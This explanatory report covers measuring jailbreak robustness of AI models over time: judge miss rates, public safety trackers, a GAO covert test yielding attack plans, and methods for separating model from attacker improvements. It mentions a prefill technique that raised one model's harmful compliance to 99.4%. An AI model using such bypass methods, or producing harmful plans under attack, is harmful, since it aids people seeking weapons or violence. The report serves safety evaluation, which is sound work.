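Judge errors probably make the models look safer than they are. On 600 human-labeled replies, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. At those rates, an attack that works on about 98% of requests would have an expected score of 75%.

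In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. These misses may partly explain the lack of universal biological jailbreaks. They can't fully explain it, because ten expert attacks met the same threshold on the older Grok 4.3. The miss rate for a particular attack may also differ from the average in the labeled sample, about two thirds of which was balanced between replies the judge had flagged and replies it had not.

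Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. The evidence supports this well for Grok and Gemini, where the judge's miss rates were similar. The labeled replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no successful jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown. Still, a judge would have to be extremely poor to report no universal jailbreaks when there were hundreds.

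### Two public trackers

Gray Swan and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis both launched public rankings of AI model safety at the start of December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. Two of the benchmarks combine single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and measure the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Both score OpenAI's and Google's newest models on the same scale.

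| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A rate for one attempt makes comparison simple but doesn't show how quickly the risk grows with retries.

The tracker also reports public contests, which, unlike the benchmarks, count each user message as an attempt. In November's contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% per attempt. Only about a quarter of the participants achieved a break, and break rates by model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are not comparable with the benchmark rates because they depend on the length of the conversation. An attacker whose only conversation ends in one break after ten messages has a break rate of 10% rather than 100%, so a shift towards longer attacks would lower contest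 rates.

Keeping the benchmark items private has the same drawback as Gray Swan's private contests, since outsiders can't check the attacks.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four of its five component tests are adapted from public ones. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, which checks whether a model still refuses under common attack techniques. The company limited this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, and plans more sophisticated attacks for later versions.

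Combining the two rates penalizes blanket refusal, but a model's index can then rise because it answers more harmless questions, with no change in its resistance to attack. Developers can also train on the public tests, so anyone interested in jailbreaks should look at the fifth component separately.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models locally, without additional safety filters. These setups reflect what a determined attacker could do with each kind of model. A low score for an open model may therefore not apply to a company's hosted version of it.

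A score can depend mainly on whether the test includes one particular technique. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. If a benchmark added that technique between two versions, Kimi's measured compliance rate could rise by as much as 99 points without any change in the model.

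### Measuring the time to a break

Time is another measure of effort. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested the four most used AI platforms in spring 2026. Its testers got a feasible plan for a physical attack from each platform in under 12 hours.

GAO and FAR.AI set different goals for their tests, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's, even though 12 hours of work at $100 an hour would cost only $1,200. GAO's testers needed one workable plan, while a FAR.AI attack had to succeed on most of 72 technical requests. A safeguard can reliably block detailed weapons questions and still let a patient user assemble a damaging plan. FAR.AI also tested newer versions of some of the models.

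GAO's 12-hour figure is difficult to compare over time. It is an upper limit for four platforms, and GAO assigned each platform to one of two scenarios and identified it only by a letter. Repeating the test could show whether 12 hours was still enough, but readers couldn't use the public summary to track one company's progress.

### An invented example of two causes

Suppose an evaluator tested a model last year and reported that the attacker reached 30% of 200 harmful goals. This year the evaluator tests two new models, A and B, with a stronger attacker, which reaches 33% of the goals on A and 70% on B. From the published scores, A looks about as safe as last year's model, and B looks much less safe.

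The evaluator then fills in the missing combinations, using the same goals, budget and judge throughout. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 30% | 72% |
| New model A | 6% | 33% |
| New model B | 2% | 70% |

Model A turns out to be much safer than last year's model. The old attacker's ASR falls by 24 points on A and the new attacker's by 39. The published scores hid this because the attacker had improved too. If $S(M, A)$ is the ASR of attacker $A$ on model $M$, with 0 for old and 1 for new, the published change splits as follows:

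$$S(M_1, A_1) - S(M_0, A_0) = \underbrace{\left[S(M_1, A_0) - S(M_0, A_0)\right]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\left[S(M_1, A_1) - S(M_1, A_0)\right]}_{\text{attacker}}.$$

For model A, this gives $-24 + 27 = +3$ points. Changing the attacker first and the model second gives $+42 - 39 = +3$. The total is the same, but the size of each part depends on the order, so the evaluator should publish all four numbers instead of a single "model effect".

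An evaluator who kept using only the old attacker would rank Model B first, but against the new attacker it is barely safer than last year's model. We would expect this if Model B's developer had trained it on the old attacker's methods.

The published scores are still useful for judging how exposed users are today. Real attackers also have access to the new methods, so the relevant comparison is 30% with 33%, and by that measure A has only kept pace with attackers.

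Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 attacks on Grok 4.3 and, two weeks later, on Grok 4.5, which allows a real comparison of the two models. Among the expert attacks, the number of universal biological jailbreaks fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher. Since the attacks stayed the same, the change must come from the models or from how the testers ran them. The testers raised the limit on reply length between the two runs, but the lower limit had cut off fewer than 0.1% of replies.

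### Versions and shared items

The simplest remedy is to number each version of a benchmark and compare scores only within a version. FAR.AI labels its standard Version 1.0, and Gray Swan keeps a public log of changes. This prevents invalid comparisons, but to compare new models with older ones, the evaluator has to rerun the older models on each new version. A continuously updated leaderboard also needs dated copies so that readers can find the score a model had at launch.

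Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish the attack success rate for each family of attack strategy with every release, and hold back a deployment if the three most effective procedures start working better. Readers can then compare the families that appear in both releases, even if the overall mix has changed. They can't do this for a newly invented family, which has no earlier figure and may matter most.

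Exam designers compare versions of a test by including some of the same questions in each. A benchmark can do this with anchor items, which are attacks that stay the same from one version to the next. The change in ASR on the anchors estimates how much the models improved, and the rest of the change in overall ASR comes from the new attacks.

Anchors fail if developers learn to block them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. FAR.AI gave the companies its unredacted results before publication so that they could fix the jailbreaks it had found. This is the responsible choice for dangerous attacks, but a low score on the same attacks next year may show only that the developers patched them. An evaluator who used them as anchors would give the new models too much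 credit.

Reusing the same harmful goals to compare scores over time is safer than reusing the same attacks, because a developer who makes a model refuse a goal under every kind of attack has improved the model's defense. Goals can also become too familiar, so some should stay private.

### Archived attackers and old models

An archived attacker generates new messages for each target, so developers can't block it by recognizing a few earlier ones. To rerun it properly, the evaluator needs the attacker model, its instructions, its memory or strategy library, and the program that connects them. An attacker built on a closed model stops working when the company withdraws that model, so an open model is better for the archive.

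Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that even an attacker kept unchanged becomes less effective as its targets become more capable, but it can still detect old weaknesses that return or persist. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI report, describes a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An old attack that succeeds on a new model is clear evidence of a problem, regardless of how attackers have changed since.

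Testing old models with new attackers is the only way to find out how much of a rise in attack success comes from better attacks. This works only if the old models are still available and unchanged.

Evaluators can lose access to a model without warning. According to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, so that interruption was temporary, but if the model had been withdrawn permanently, evaluators could not have run new attackers on it.

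If the old model is no longer available, an evaluator can estimate the missing score using a reference model that faced both attackers. In the invented example, suppose last year's model became unavailable before anyone tested the new attacker on it. On an open reference model, the old attacker reached 50% of goals and the new one 80%, so the odds of success rose fourfold. Applying the same increase to last year's model turns 30% into about 63%. The true figure was 72%, because the new attacker's gain over the old one was larger on that model than on the reference. An evaluator relying on the estimate would conclude that model B, at 70%, was worse than its predecessor, when it was slightly better.

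### Cost and time as a common scale

The time or money needed to break a defense can be more useful than success rates for tracking progress. Success rates become uninformative near 0% or 100%, but the hours or dollars needed can keep rising as defenses get stronger. Attackers can also use any method under these measures, so a test can continue when old methods stop working.

Neither is a stable unit, however. FAR.AI's formula multiplies by the price of a query, so if a developer halves its prices, the model appears half as hard to break. Evaluators can avoid this by also reporting the number of queries. Hours depend on who is attacking and with what tools, and an expert with a new AI assistant may need less time even if the safeguards are no weaker. To account for this, the evaluator would need to have the same kind of expert attack an old model with the new tools, which raises the problem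 of access again.

The time to a first success also varies widely by chance. If successes arrived at random at a steady average rate of one per ten hours, a single tester would have about a 26% chance of succeeding within three hours and a 14% chance of needing more than twenty. Breaking one model quickly and another slowly is therefore weak evidence that the second is safer. When nobody succeeds, evaluators learn only that a first success would have taken longer than the time allowed.

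A first success may also be trivial or extremely serious. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating scale modeled on the one used for software vulnerabilities. The scale would grade a jailbreak by the capability it provides, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Reporting the time to first success at each severity level would make the measure more meaningful, provided the levels were defined the same way each year.

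Evaluators should run every new attacker on all the older models that are still available, and do so before any planned withdrawal, because nobody can run a missed test once a model is gone. Developers could help by giving trusted evaluators access to retired models and the filters that originally protected them.
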